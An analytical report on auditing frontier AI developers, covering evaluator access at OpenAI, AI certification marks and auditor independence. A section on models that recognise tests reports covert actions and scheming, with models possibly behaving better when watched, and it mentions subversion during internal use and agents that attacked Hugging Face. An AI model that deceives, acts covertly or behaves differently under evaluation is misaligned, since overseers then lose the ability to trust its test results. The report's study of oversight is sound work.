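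The assessor's right to describe refusals improves on the summer's monitoring review, because readers can discount a conclusion if they know what the assessor couldn't see. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap, because a company may use its most capable model internally for some time before releasing it.

### Is this employee-like access?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its pilot does not provide comparable access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied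 that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The lack of standards is a weak excuse for giving less than Altman promised, since his promise set a standard of its own. The AI Evaluator Forum has also published a standard, AEF-1, on the conditions evaluators need, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. OpenAI has a better argument for some limits, which is that an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival. CNA reports that this concern is common among AI companies. Assessors already accept company devices, supervised rooms and confidentiality agreements, which address that risk without requiring the company to choose the questions.

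Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face inquiry until the company fired him. He argues that embedded auditing only works if auditors get employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He may have a grievance, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because an auditor with a fixed task can't follow an unexpected clue into another department.

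In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, with its transcripts and monitors, and could ask for more. Neither man publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes, so it is hard to say who is right.

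The dispute matters because one of the four claims Apollo has to show is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single transcript could disprove that, but Apollo can't confirm it by studying one training run, even a very large one. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That report would still be useful if Apollo stated what missing evidence would have settled the question.

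The newsletter writer thezvi says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's work is relevant to whether the company's tests are adequate, and Apollo's and METR's findings are relevant to whether its precautions work. A compliance review would be easier than any of these assessments, but OpenAI hasn't announced one.

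### Vague and changing promises

An auditor can check a promise to switch on a filter before release, but a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to check because almost any safeguard could satisfy it. The auditor can ask what the developer meant at the time, but a developer that never decided will have no records to show. It is best to list such commitments in the report as impossible to verify, because leaving them out or counting them as fulfilled rewards the developer for vague drafting.

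Developers also revise their frameworks after an audit. At the pace of Anthropic's revisions in 2026, a certificate could be four versions out of date within five months. The certificate needn't lapse with every revision, but the auditor should compare each new version with the old one and say publicly whether the audit's conclusion still applies, especially if the developer has raised a threshold or dropped a safeguard.

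### Models that recognise a test

Assessors have to consider that AI models may behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo in which researchers trained two models to read and reason about rules against covert actions before acting. A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

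OpenAI cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted these apparently excellent results. The training may have made the models more honest, or better at noticing when their honesty was being tested. An auditor who saw only the test scores couldn't tell these explanations apart.

Records of ordinary use can help, because real tasks give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. If covert actions are rare in tests but common in ordinary use, the test scores are misleading. This is a good reason for Apollo to want evidence from OpenAI's internal use of its models. Assessors with deeper access can also examine a model's internal workings for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of examination in AAL-2. Neither method is conclusive, so an auditor should say how much of its conclusion depends on tests the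 model might have recognised.

### Certificates that lapse

A developer that releases a model every six weeks will release eight or nine between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend examining each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would detect day-to-day changes in how models behave.

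They also want every finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and at AAL-3 a certification would automatically weaken when something material changed. In the worked example, the finding on safeguard Y could lapse if the developer replaced the filter, released a model with a much higher score or discovered that attackers had got past the filter. The developer would usually learn of such changes first, so it would have to notify the auditor. Monitoring could detect a change in the model's answers, but it could not detect that the only person willing to stop a release had resigned.

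If every change to a filter ended the certificate, a developer that found a dangerous flaw in December might put off fixing it until after the January audit. It would be better to let the developer make urgent repairs at once and give the auditor a few weeks to check them. If only large changes counted, a developer could split one large change into ten small ones, so the auditor should also add up the changes since its last visit. A change to one safeguard shouldn't automatically invalidate unrelated findings, such as those on the security of the developer's data centres.

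## What do existing AI certificates and marks cover?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google Cloud hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI work. CEPA, a think tank, calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark". Companies can also get a certificate for a single AI agent or for how they manage one product's risks. These certificates usually don't mean that an auditor tested the model for dangerous capabilities, though a buyer may assume they do.

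### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, meaning its requirements apply to how an organisation makes and checks decisions. A company has to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to the consultancy Pivot Point Security (2025).

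The company doesn't have to apply all 38 controls. It lists the ones it considers applicable in a Statement of Applicability, and the auditor checks the company against that list. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". For example, one of the annex's objectives is for the company to assess how its AI systems affect people and society, but the company chooses the method and decides how much harm is acceptable.

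The certifier audits the company in two stages. In Stage 1, it examines the design of the management system, including the company's inventory of AI systems and its impact assessments, according to Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*. The company then has to run the management system long enough to produce records. In Stage 2, the certifier samples those records, as Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* explains. It might pick five product launches and ask who approved each one, when, and based on which risk assessment.

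The certificate lasts three years under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and reassesses the whole system before the certificate expires. An online guide, also called *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), adds that surveillance auditors look especially closely at AI systems introduced since the Stage 2 audit. An AI incident or a change of scope can lead to an extra audit.

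### What the developers' certificates cover

Schellman, an accredited American certifier, issued Anthropic's certificate. Anthropic (2025) announced it that January as independent validation that the company has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing AI risks. The announcement also says the certificate builds on earlier work, including Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers could mistake this for a claim that Schellman audited the policy.

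The scope of Anthropic's certificate is hard to find without the certificate itself, which buyers can get from Anthropic's online trust centre. Anthropic lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register of security credentials, shows that Anthropic holds a certificate but not which systems it covers.

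OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives a broader scope, which covers the company's "consumer and business AI products and models" in its role as a producer and provider of AI. It is unclear whether this includes a model that only OpenAI's staff use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a testing environment, so it is also unclear whether the attack would have justified an extra audit. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products each of its security and privacy audits covers, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

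Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. The training of new Gemini models isn't on that list.

OpenAI displays its certificate under "Our accreditations", in a row of badges that includes STAR Level One, which is a self-assessment. Visitors therefore see OpenAI's judgement of itself beside those of outside auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance says a company gets a higher designation, STAR for AI 42001, by submitting both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a scored self-assessment.

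### How a dangerous model could pass

Suppose a developer's new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer has recorded the danger in its risk register and made a vice-president responsible for it. After a formal review, she accepted the risk and scheduled another review in six months. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that the assessment took place, that she had the authority to accept the risk and that the company held the next review on time. A good auditor might well question her decision, but the standard contains no capability threshold or test that the developer would have failed. Likewise, an auditor could check whether the right people had approved Anthropic's rewritten safety framework, but the standard gives no basis for calling its thresholds too high.

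The certificate is still useful for safety because a company with a certified management system is more likely to have the good records that the imaginary audit of safeguard Y depended on. Those records would make a later audit of its safety framework cheaper and more reliable.

### AIUC-1 and the insurance behind it

AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), addresses a system's behavior much more directly. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

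AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company limits which payment tools the agent can use, caps its transactions and records each action. It may also require a person to approve sensitive payments. A separate test then checks whether the agent can be made to take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data. According to Sensiba, an outside auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC runs the tests, which include thousands of adversarial prompts.

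AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, one of the approved auditors. AIUC first looks for gaps and helps the client close them. It then runs its tests, and the auditor completes the full audit. AIUC may therefore test safeguards that it helped to design. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, forbids certifiers from giving their clients this kind of advice.

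The certificate is valid for 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC still recommends that financial institutions treat a new model as a reason to reassess, and says that this kind of assurance does not guarantee safety.

Since July 2026, companies certified under AIUC-1 have been able to display an "AIUC-1 AI Agent Trustmark" in the Cloud Security Alliance's register (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). The mark appears on a company's listing, but the assessment covers particular agents. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to certify. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit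 covered.

AIUC-1 mentions catastrophic risk. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarises one control as "implement or document guardrails to prevent AI-enabled catastrophic system misuse". The words "or document" weaken the control considerably, and Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls. A company that builds a customer-service agent on someone else's model could presumably cite the model developer's safeguards, and the mark would then depend on promises that AIUC had not checked.

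Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that agents with AIUC-1 certification could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less for cars with airbags. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, already has an insurance policy for its voice agents that depends on AIUC-1 certification and more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*.

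AIUC also sells insurance, and its founders argue that this keeps it honest because it would lose money if certified agents caused harm. That is plausible for frequent, small losses such as unauthorised refunds, but much less so for a biological attack, which could cost far more than the policy would pay.

### BSI's three schemes

The British Standards Institution (BSI) certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001 and audits controls for AIUC-1. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three more assessments that BSI announced on 14 October 2026.

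The first is for biometric systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as remote identification and emotion recognition. BSI reviews the provider's quality management and technical documentation and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. BSI is not yet a notified body under the Act, so the assessment is a pilot and only helps a company prepare for formal certification.

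The second tests a finished application built on a large language model, such as a chatbot or a tool that summarises documents. BSI can measure whether the answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of toxic language. Testing the application is sensible because a company's own data, instructions and filters can make a good model perform badly. The customer receives an evaluation of the application's strengths and weaknesses.

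Only the third scheme awards a mark. BSI uses the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO/IEC 23894 standard to assess how well a company identifies and controls the risks of a particular product, model or system. A successful company gets a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust. Biometric Update gives no period of validity for any of the three schemes, so buyers should check the certificate for an expiry date.

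The schemes are separate, so a chatbot could apparently carry the Mark of Trust without taking the performance test. A frontier developer could also seek the mark for a model. The assessment would then cover that model's risks, which are closer to the subject of a safety framework than what ISO/IEC 42001 covers. But under both reference documents, the company decides how much risk to tolerate.

### Government-backed testing

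Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify in 2022. It combines technical tests with questions about a company's procedures. A company can run it on its own system and show customers the resulting report. AI Verify sets no pass mark and doesn't certify that a system is safe. If the company does the testing itself, the report is a first-party assessment, even though the software comes from the government.

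Germany's government-funded MISSION KI initiative has produced a voluntary quality standard for AI. The standard's test report shows how far a system meets the requirements and where it could improve, according to VDE's *MISSION KI*. A buyer can learn more from a report with degrees of compliance than from a seal that looks the same on every product. However, the standard is for low-risk AI, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*. In July 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a draft audit framework for a wider range of AI systems and took comments until the end of August, according to usd's *A5* (2026).

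| Certificate or report | What does the assessor examine? | Who assesses? | What can the holder fairly claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI within a stated scope | A certification body | "We have a working process for managing AI risks" |
| AIUC-1 | Particular agents and the controls around them | An AIUC-approved auditor, with tests by AIUC | "These agents met the standard at their last audit" |
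| BSI performance assessment | The output of a finished application | BSI | "The application got these results in these tests" |
| BSI Mark of Trust for AI risk management | How a company manages one product's risks | BSI | "We manage this product's risks in line with two recognised frameworks" |
| AI Verify | One system and the procedures around it | The company or a tester it hires | "We ran these tests and disclosed the results" |

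### Do buyers understand the marks?

Sellers of certification say buyers want it. BSI cites a survey by the research firm FocalData in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. Schellman's *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (2026) reports a surge of interest in ISO/IEC 42001. Both companies profit from interest in certification. The survey question is easy to agree with, and agreeing doesn't show that a business leader would pay more for a certified product or knows what an auditor examined.

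Companies' behaviour is somewhat better evidence. The accounting firm Aprio (2026) obtained accreditation to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which it says help clients answer tenders and security reviews. The ElevenLabs policy shows that at least one insurer will make cover depend on a certificate. Neither example shows that certified systems cause less harm. The American children's privacy programmes also attracted members, but Reyes and colleagues found no observable effect on compliance.

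Neither CEPA nor Zeltser sells these certificates, but both offer informed opinions rather than measurements. CEPA thinks evidence of an outside audit is valuable to nervous corporate customers. Zeltser says the clearest reason for a vendor to get AIUC-1 would be that buyers ask for it.

A useful experiment would show two groups of buyers the same product, with a mark for only one group, and ask both groups what they think an assessor checked. If many buyers thought ISO/IEC 42001 certification involved testing whether a model helps people build weapons, the mark would be increasing their trust because of a test the standard doesn't require.

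### No mark for safety frameworks

None of these certificates establishes that a frontier developer follows its safety framework, and no other mark appears to do so. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit might check this in part if the developer made its framework part of the certified management system and the auditor happened to sample the relevant decisions. But a developer could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the AIUC-1 trustmark and the BSI Mark of Trust, and still have released a model without a safeguard it committed to in its framework.

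Certification schemes for AI systems are scarce, according to Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), who present an audit framework from the certifier TÜV AUSTRIA. ISO and IEC are drafting guidance on building such schemes. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives 3 November 2026 as the end of the public comment period in Germany. A scheme owner could use the finished guidance to design a mark for safety frameworks, but would still have to decide which thresholds and safeguards are good enough to earn it.

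## Can assessors be independent if developers choose and pay them?

Any future mark for safety frameworks would depend on assessors that developers usually choose and often pay. A field trial with polluting factories in India found that this arrangement produced mostly worthless reports, and that changing it made the reports much better. It is less clear whether the same changes would work for AI, because a frontier developer also controls what its assessor can see.

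### How a client influences the result

A developer can get a lenient report by shopping around, even if every assessor is honest. Take a hypothetical case in which five assessors each have an independent 30% chance of approving a borderline safety framework. If the developer can approach them one at a time and publish only the first approval, its chance of getting one is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Starting with an assessor known for leniency shortens the search, so lenient assessors attract clients.

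An assessor may also soften its report to win the next contract. An assessor that takes no fee can face the same pressure if it needs access to unreleased models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR says it takes no other payment from them.

An auditor that also sells its client advice, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron, has more to lose than the audit fee. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide the field's first embedded evaluators. Accenture already had a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that the companies' press releases didn't address the potential conflict. Even if the two teams never speak to each other, a bad evaluation could hurt demand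 for the tools Accenture promotes.

People also move between developers and assessors. For example, OpenAI's former policy chief founded a non-profit institute that calls for independent audits of frontier models (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Former employees may still have friends or shares at the company, though some become its toughest critics. Assessors who hope to work for a developer later are probably a bigger worry, because they have a reason to please it now.

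### The Gujarat trial

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a certified auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The court had anticipated conflicts of interest, so a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

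Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

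- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
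- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. The back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

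Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from changed incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

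The dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved its severe threats for the worst violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit.

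Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They can't say which of the four parts mattered most, because each plant got all four. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They also warn that over a longer period, back-checkers might collude with auditors.

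### What carries over to AI

A back-checker in Gujarat could sample the same boiler chimney ten days after the auditor. The nearest equivalent in AI is to rerun an assessor's test on a saved copy of the same model with the same settings, or to compare the assessor's account of the developer's tests with computing logs. These checks would work for compliance claims, such as whether the developer tested a model before releasing it, but would work badly for judging whether a framework is adequate. Two good assessors can disagree about adequacy, so a bonus for matching the second assessor's opinion would reward conformity.

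Back-checkers should sample individual findings within every AI audit, as they sampled readings in Gujarat. If there were a dozen audits and they checked 20% of them, they would cover only two or three.

More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat trial than it needed, but CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups that assess AI, most of them non-profits. If only three can test for biological weapons risks, a developer can easily guess which one will assess it, and the authorities will hesitate to ban any of them for poor work. AI assessors also have only about a dozen potential clients, whereas an auditor who upset one plant in Gujarat had hundreds of others.

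The trial also depended on a regulator that punished bad results. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants. Illinois's penalties will be small for a large developer, so making AI audits more honest may change behaviour less than it did in the trial, unless customers or insurers also act on the audits.

### Credit ratings after 2008

The credit-rating industry has faced a similar problem because companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay them. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Reformers still let sellers pay for their own ratings.

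Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that found signs of bias in credit ratings. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by bundles of debt). The team that monitored these securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and differences between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but differences between companies can't explain the second result, because both agencies rated the same companies.

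In 2008, Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. An agency could then keep its fee even if the issuer disliked the rating, but the issuer could still take its next bond to a rival. California's SB 813 has the same weakness because it bans fees that depend on the result but lets the developer choose its next assessor. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis, limited the other services agencies could sell to the companies they rated, but issuers still pay the largest agencies for most of their ratings.

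Credit ratings also suggest that reputation may not keep AI assessors honest. Duflo and colleagues think auditors have better incentives when a market has few of them, but they conclude from recent American history that this isn't enough without oversight. Reputation should work even less well in AI, where catastrophes are much rarer than bond defaults.

### The evidence from AI

Assessors have begun to describe this pressure in public. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor registration law, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", and that she wondered what they were not saying.

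These statements show that the pressure exists, but not that anyone has softened a finding. Some evaluators have clearly resisted it. METR's report writer publicly disparaged his own inquiry at OpenAI, and Apollo's head of research criticised the company's access terms while his team was still working there. But readers usually can't tell when a report has been softened, and nobody has back-checked AI evaluations as the researchers did in Gujarat.

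The developers' bargaining power is easier to document. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to evaluate Astra in five business days before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four days, according to a disclosure cited by NPR. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary, and the European Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, uses the same figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

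Evaluators had even less access a few years ago. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that METR seemed to have had no special pre-release access to models since the first half of 2023. Evaluators have gained access since then, so they have more to lose if developers withdraw it.

Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the company had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Employees who are afraid will tell evaluators less, whoever is right about the dismissals.

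In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluation. They urged the leading AI companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control over their reports and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested giving several groups the same level of access as the company's own safety staff. A developer would then gain less by dropping a critical evaluator, because the other groups could confirm the criticism.

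But the companies would still choose the groups. A 2024 open letter asked for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, partly to stop companies from selecting their own evaluators, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* is a related proposal for companies to promise legal protection for good-faith safety research.

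Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) defines independence more strictly than ISO does. It counts research under contract with a developer as second-party, and only research without a contract as third-party. By that definition, none of the four organisations embedded at OpenAI is a third party. But researchers without a contract tend to have the least access, because they can usually test only what the public can use.

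### Seven remedies

| Remedy | Does it stop shopping for leniency? | Does it reduce the fear of losing repeat work? | Does it reduce the fear of losing access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | No | Slightly | No |
| Neutral assignment | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rotation | No | Partly | No |
| Cooling-off periods | No | No | No |
| Public funding | Only if the government also chooses | Only if the government also chooses | No |
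| Assessor liability | Partly | Partly | No |
| Publication rights | Partly | No | No |

Siegel Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Giving a dozen developers one limited audit each would take only $3.6 million to $7.2 million, based on the $300,000 to $600,000 per audit estimated earlier.

A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would create an AI Assessment Fund, initially financed through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association. That would be quick, but it would replace developers' separate payments with a fund they control together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as something its member firms use "where appropriate", so the fund would need independent trustees and compulsory contributions. Pooling the money also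 does little by itself. Duflo and colleagues point out that industrial plants that still chose their auditors would keep looking for favourable ones, even if a central pool paid them.

**Neutral assignment.** The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would assign auditors, and Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended that California consider having state officials assign them. This remedy has the best evidence, although the Gujarat trial tested it together with back-checks and higher pay. The assigning body would need enough expertise to match assessors to jobs, and developers would have to let assessors they hadn't chosen into secure areas. A developer couldn't replace an assigned assessor with a friendlier one, but it could still be slow to answer questions.

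Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making public companies change auditors regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not require it. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors' terms did not stop them from inventing pollution readings, because each new auditor also needed plants to hire it. Rotation also loses knowledge of the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the client takes time to understand, as a frontier developer surely does. An assigned term of about three years seems a reasonable compromise.

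**Cooling-off periods.** California's AB 1405 already restricts people who move from a developer to its auditor. An early version of the bill also banned the reverse move, which would address the risk that assessors favour a developer they hope to work for. But such a ban would make recruitment harder in a field with few specialists, and assessment organisations would still need repeat work from developers.

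Governments could pay assessors or run the tests themselves, so assessors wouldn't depend on developers or donors for money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model", and the Tech Policy Press proposal calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. Public money can also be unpredictable, as the PCAOB's budget cuts showed.

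**Assessor liability.** Courts can hold assessors responsible for careless work, as one did with TÜV Rheinland over the PIP breast implants. But liability gives assessors a reason to be careful only if someone is likely to discover their mistakes. Auditors in Gujarat risked losing their certification for false reports, but the threat had little effect because they worked with very little oversight. And an AI assessor that earned $600,000 from an audit couldn't pay for a $1 billion catastrophe. Unlimited liability would drive small non-profits out of assessment or make their reports too vague to be useful, so capped liability backed by insurance would be more practical.

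Giving assessors editorial control over what they publish, as demanded in the 2026 letter, is probably the easiest remedy, though they would still have to leave out dangerous details and trade secrets. Siegel Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. If all five assessors in the earlier example could publish, the developer couldn't hide the rejections that came before its approval.

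Disclosure has already worked on a small scale. The public knows about SecureBio's four days because SecureBio answered AEF-1's questions about its working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum planned its launch with speakers from METR, Transluce, SecureBio and other groups. These groups could gain some bargaining power if they all refused work that falls far below their own standard, but SecureBio accepted the four days. The right to publish also doesn't stop a developer from excluding a critic from assessing its next model.

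### Who loses when a report is inconclusive?

None of these remedies takes away the developer's control over access. A law can help. Illinois's, for example, will entitle auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But an auditor has to know that a document exists before asking for it, and a dispute over what is "reasonably necessary" could continue past the model's release.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* raises the more basic objection that evaluators let developers continue until a third party can show that a particular system is dangerous. An inconclusive report then helps the developer, which can gain by giving an assessor too little time or too few records. If developers instead had to show that a model was safe enough before releasing it, an inconclusive report would delay the release, and they would have a strong reason to share their records.

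Changing the burden of proof would probably give assessors more access than changing who pays them would. But current tests often can't show whether a model is safe, even when the assessor has all the access it wants. Regulators would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, or they could end up blocking harmless models along with dangerous ones.

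## What goes wrong when adherence is voluntary?

Even a fully independent assessor can examine only the developers that agree to be assessed. In a voluntary scheme, a careless developer can stay out, join without changing its behaviour, or leave when keeping a promise becomes expensive. The best-studied older schemes, for website privacy and chemical pollution, attracted companies with worse records than those that stayed out.

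### Who gains from a mark

Suppose a trustmark brings a developer $10 million in extra business, the audit costs $2 million, and thorough testing costs $12 million. A careful developer already does the testing, so it gains $8 million by joining. A careless developer would have to pay for both the testing and the audit, so it would lose $4 million. Only careful developers join, so buyers can rely on the mark. In general, a mark worth *V* separates the two kinds of developer if earning it costs careful ones less than *V* and careless ones more.

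This fails if a careless developer can pass without running the tests. Suppose it pays for the audit and spends another $1 million on convincing paperwork, for a total cost *k* of $3 million. With probability *p*, somebody discovers the deception, and the developer loses the mark's value *V* and pays a penalty *F*. Its expected gain is (1 − *p*)*V* − *k* − *pF*. If *V* is $10 million, *p* is 10% and *F* is $5 million, it gains 0.9 × $10 million − $3 million − $0.5 million, or $5.5 million, so it joins.

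Cheating stops paying when *p* is greater than (*V* − *k*) ÷ (*V* + *F*):

| Penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum per violation) | 64% |
| $5 million | 47% |
| $60 million | 10% |
| $600 million (the EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue) | 1% |

If the penalty for cheating is small, checks have to catch most cheats. Occasional checks could be enough if the penalty is very large and developers believe the authorities would impose it.

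Weak checks can also make a mark misleading. A careful developer with a good reputation may decide that the mark isn't worth the audit fee, while a careless one needs it to reassure buyers. If four of ten careful developers and eight of ten careless ones join, only a third of the developers with the mark are careful, compared with three-quarters of those without it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, uses Bayes' rule to show that a mark should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy companies are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones.

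### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Edelman tested this condition on TRUSTe, then the best-known seal for website privacy. He compared TRUSTe's membership list with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised as a board member. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

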